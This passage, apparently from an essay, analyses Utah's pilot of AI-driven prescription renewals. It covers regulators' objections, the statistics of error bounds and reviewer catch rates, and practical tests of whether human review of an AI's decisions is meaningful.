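The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it launched. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

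The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invites the board to look at the data.

This is a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when no physician will review a renewal before the patient gets it. The answer also depends on physicians catching errors in the decisions they review, which Biro's study gives reason to doubt.

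The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been scrupulous, but they knew they were judging their employer's system, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. The agreement protects company clinicians from professional discipline when they are the named prescriber on a renewal and rely on the AI, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. These clinicians are named on the prescription but have little of the knowledge they would need to take real responsibility for it.

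In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, also report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they did with one another. That is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the independent evaluators found the same.

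Critics did get the state to tighten the pilot. In its May memorandum, the policy office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. For rivaroxaban and two similar medicines, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, current laboratory values on file, and a visit to a physician after about 90 days. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's assurance that the list already left out drugs that need routine monitoring. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

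### Where the pilot stood at the end of 2026

In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch, so the state had not hurried the move. The agreement, which the last party signed on 24 October 2025, was for 12 months and could be extended once. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on 1 December 2026, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

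Utah has begun to copy the design. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, will write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

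On 24 November the policy office published a draft law for the 2027 session that is stricter about what counts as review. According to Nonalgorithmic, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count, nor does review by a clinician who has too many cases or too little time or information.

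By that definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would still allow the other two phases, but only under a temporary agreement with the state that could not waive malpractice liability. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had objected in May that staged pilots replace continuous human review with intermittent review. The state in effect concedes this in its draft and treats it as a reason to supervise the company more closely.

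### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails once in 500 cases will often get through 250 without failing.

If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

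(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This 95% upper bound is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.24% for the 1,250 cases in Utah's first two phases together. Even if the first phase had no serious errors, the next 1,000 patients could still receive 12 seriously wrong renewals, and all 1,000 would get their medicine before anyone reviewed the decision. At an error rate of 0.24%, a system that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 240 serious errors a year. The true rates may be far lower, but these cases alone couldn't show it. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, a service would need 30,000 cases without a serious error.

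One serious error in 250 cases raises the bound only modestly, to about 1.9%, but the error may reveal a fault that affects many other patients.

The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, a clean record can hide missed errors, and the bound becomes 3/(*cn*). With a catch rate of one in three, roughly what Biro's study found, 250 clean cases would give a bound of only 3.6%, and 1,250 would give 0.72%. A service therefore can't calculate the bound from a clean record unless it knows its reviewers' catch rate.

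An overall count can also miss problems in rare groups, which is why the disagreement about Utah's 250 cases matters. If ten of the 250 patients take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class and finding no errors would have lowered that limit to 1.2% for every class, but the state's list has at least nine classes, so the first phase would have needed 2,250 cases or more. A compromise that needs fewer reviews would be to require a separate count only for the classes in which a mistake is most dangerous.

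Cases also have to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Three renewals for the same healthy patient are weaker evidence than one renewal each for three patients, so the agreement is right to count patients.

Sampling in the third phase would find common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose the system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them, or one in 200, are seriously wrong. A 5% sample (100 renewals) would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones, and a 10% sample about a 63% chance. The service could improve on this without doing more checks by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and very few renewals of vitamin D, which is also on the list.

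### Why agreement is not correctness

If the AI is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. A rising agreement rate can therefore mean that the AI is improving or that its reviewers have stopped reading the recommendations.

Utah's reviewers questioned 9% of the recommendations, but the results cannot show how many of the other 91% were correct. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician would see nothing alarming in the interview and might well agree with a wrong recommendation, because both lacked the same information.

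Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also be influenced by it, as the radiologists were in Dratsch's experiment. If so, comparing their decisions with the AI's partly measures that influence.

### Five ways to test whether oversight is real

A service can learn more by testing the reviewers as well as the AI. Each of the following measurements can mislead on its own, so it is best to use several.

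**Planted errors** measure the catch rate directly. Staff put made-up cases with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. In Utah, a planted case might show a patient on rivaroxaban mentioning black stools halfway through the interview and the AI still recommending renewal. The software must keep planted cases from reaching a pharmacy or a patient, even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the service plants errors, but not which cases are planted.

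To estimate a catch rate to within *d* with 95% confidence, a service needs about 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*d*² planted errors. The number is largest when the catch rate *c* is 50%. For a margin of 10 percentage points,

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If reviewers catch 60 of the 96 planted errors, their catch rate is about 63%, give or take 10 percentage points. With only 25 planted errors, the margin could be as wide as 20 points. A hospital that drafts 2,000 replies a day could plant 96 errors in a week's work without anyone noticing. In a first phase of 250 patients, that many would make up more than a quarter of the queue, and reviewers would soon be on the alert. A small pilot therefore has to run its first phase for longer or accept a rougher estimate.

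The result is bad if reviewers catch a smaller share of the planted errors than the service assumed when it decided that review made the conversations safe. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones will inflate the catch rate, so staff should model them on mistakes the system has actually made, and include omissions as well as wrong statements. The miss rate in the formula for whether review reduces errors is one minus the catch rate.

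**Blind second review** shows whether reviewers are following the AI. A clinician from outside the team decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the first reviewers' decisions match the AI's in 91% of cases and the blind reviewers' decisions match in only 75%, the first reviewers are probably deferring to the AI. The sample has to include approved cases, whereas Utah's second physicians seem to have looked only at cases the first physician held back.

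Clinicians also disagree among themselves, so a disagreement between the AI and a blind reviewer doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. If two blind reviewers assess each case, the service can see how much disagreement is normal. But both may miss the same fact if they read only the AI's interview, so in some cases the second reviewer should have the full medical record or speak to the patient.

**Reading time** is the easiest test, because the software already records when a reviewer opens and releases a draft. If the message and the draft take more than a minute to read, an approval after ten seconds suggests that the reviewer didn't read them properly. The service should count these short approvals, since the average time can look acceptable even when there are many of them.

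Long review times prove much less, because the reviewer may have answered the telephone with the draft open, and one who knows that managers watch the clock can wait before clicking. An experienced pharmacist may also be right to approve a simple reply quickly. Recording whether the reviewer opened the treatment record also helps, though a reviewer can open it without reading it.

**Override rates** show how often reviewers change or refuse what the AI proposes. A rate near zero is worrying if other tests find errors. For example, if blind review shows that 5% of drafts need correcting and reviewers correct 1%, they are missing at least four out of five faulty drafts.

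Reviewers may also override few drafts because the AI is good, or many because they are fussy. In Utah, second physicians disagreed with most of the first physicians' requests for more information. Services should therefore count only changes that affect the advice, and compare reviewers who receive similar cases. If one pharmacist overrides 6% of drafts and a colleague overrides none, the service should read a few of each pharmacist's cases before deciding which of them has the problem.

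**Outcomes for users** are the reason for oversight and the hardest thing to measure. A service can phone a random sample of users a week or a month later and ask what they did with the advice and what happened. With permission, it can also check hospital and pharmacy records. It would be a bad sign if users had more emergency visits, missed doses or lost appeals than similar people who dealt only with staff.

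An absence of reported harm is easily mistaken for a good outcome. Doctronic has to report the harm it becomes aware of, but it may never learn about a patient who starts bleeding three weeks after a renewal and goes to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot. The comparison with other patients can mislead too, because people who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier. The policy office acknowledges in its memorandum that the self-selection bias among users is unknown. Serious harm should also be rare, so there may be none in a small pilot even if the system raises the risk.

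### When to relax

These tests can supply the pass marks that Utah's agreement lacks. The service should write them down before it sees any results, and someone who gains nothing from the expansion should judge whether it has met them. For moving from prior approval to review afterwards, reasonable conditions would be:

1. Reviewers have caught a set share of planted errors, so that a clean record means something.
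2. The upper bound on serious errors, adjusted for that catch rate, is below a limit the organisation is prepared to defend in public.
3. Blind reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another.
4. Staff have shown in a drill that they can reach users and correct a mistake before it does lasting harm.

The fourth condition will keep some conversations under prior approval even if the results are good. Under Utah's second phase, a physician reviews a renewal soon after the AI issues it. If the medicine is a blood pressure tablet the patient has taken for years, a correction the next morning will usually be early enough. But a patient with an undetected ulcer who collects rivaroxaban that afternoon may have taken it before the correction arrives. The service should relax oversight for one kind of conversation at a time, and may never relax it for all of them.

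A manager needs evidence from blind review or from outcomes before arguing that a low catch rate justifies dropping human review. The reviewers' work adds little if they catch little, but the evidence that the AI makes few errors may come from those same reviewers.

### When to tighten again

The service also has to decide beforehand what will bring the stricter checks back.

| Event | What the service does at once | What has to happen before it relaxes again |
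|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or thresholds | Returns the affected conversations to prior approval and reruns the old tests | The new version meets the original pass marks on new cases |
| New user group, language or type of request | Starts that group in the first phase, while others carry on | The group builds up its own record |
| Serious incident | Stops that kind of conversation and searches earlier ones for the same fault | Someone finds the cause and tests the repair on similar cases |
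| Falling catch rate | Gives each reviewer fewer drafts | Reviewers pass another round of planted errors |

The count of clean cases restarts when the software changes, because 1,250 clean cases with the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The charity behind the eating disorder chatbot Tessa couldn't have applied this rule, because it didn't know the software had changed. Mello warns of the same risk in Utah, because a supplier may be able to alter a system substantially with much less scrutiny once a state has accepted it.

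Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since physicians had found it overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. If the AI approved exactly those cases too, it would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%, and about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it used to leave to a physician. It would probably also approve some cases that needed a physician. Either way, the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use. The policy office has said that it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution, which is sensible while the evidence is this thin.

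New groups of drugs or users need their own track record for the same reason that rare drug classes do. Doctronic hopes to add some of the injections it first left out, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, but hundreds of sound renewals of blood pressure tablets would be poor evidence of how well it would handle those injections. Similarly, if a housing service opens its chatbot to people who write in another language, its earlier record would be poor evidence of how well it serves them.

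One serious incident should be enough for the service to tighten oversight, without waiting for statistics. If a patient bleeds after a wrong renewal, the service should stop renewing that medicine automatically and look for other patients who gave similar answers. If it turns out that no reviewer could have prevented the harm, the service can quickly relax oversight again.

A falling catch rate needs more careful interpretation, because some of the change will be due to chance. With 96 planted errors in each round, a drop of less than about 14 percentage points may be due to chance alone. If the rate falls from 80% to 60%, the service should give reviewers fewer drafts or add more reviewers. Asking the same reviewers to check more would probably make things worse.

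Tightening oversight also requires people. A hospital that has relaxed to sampling may have kept only three of its 18 reviewers, too few to restore prior approval the morning after a bad update. It could keep some clinicians trained and on call, or arrange to borrow them. Otherwise its only quick remedy is to switch off the chatbot for the affected conversations, and it should decide in advance who will answer those patients instead.
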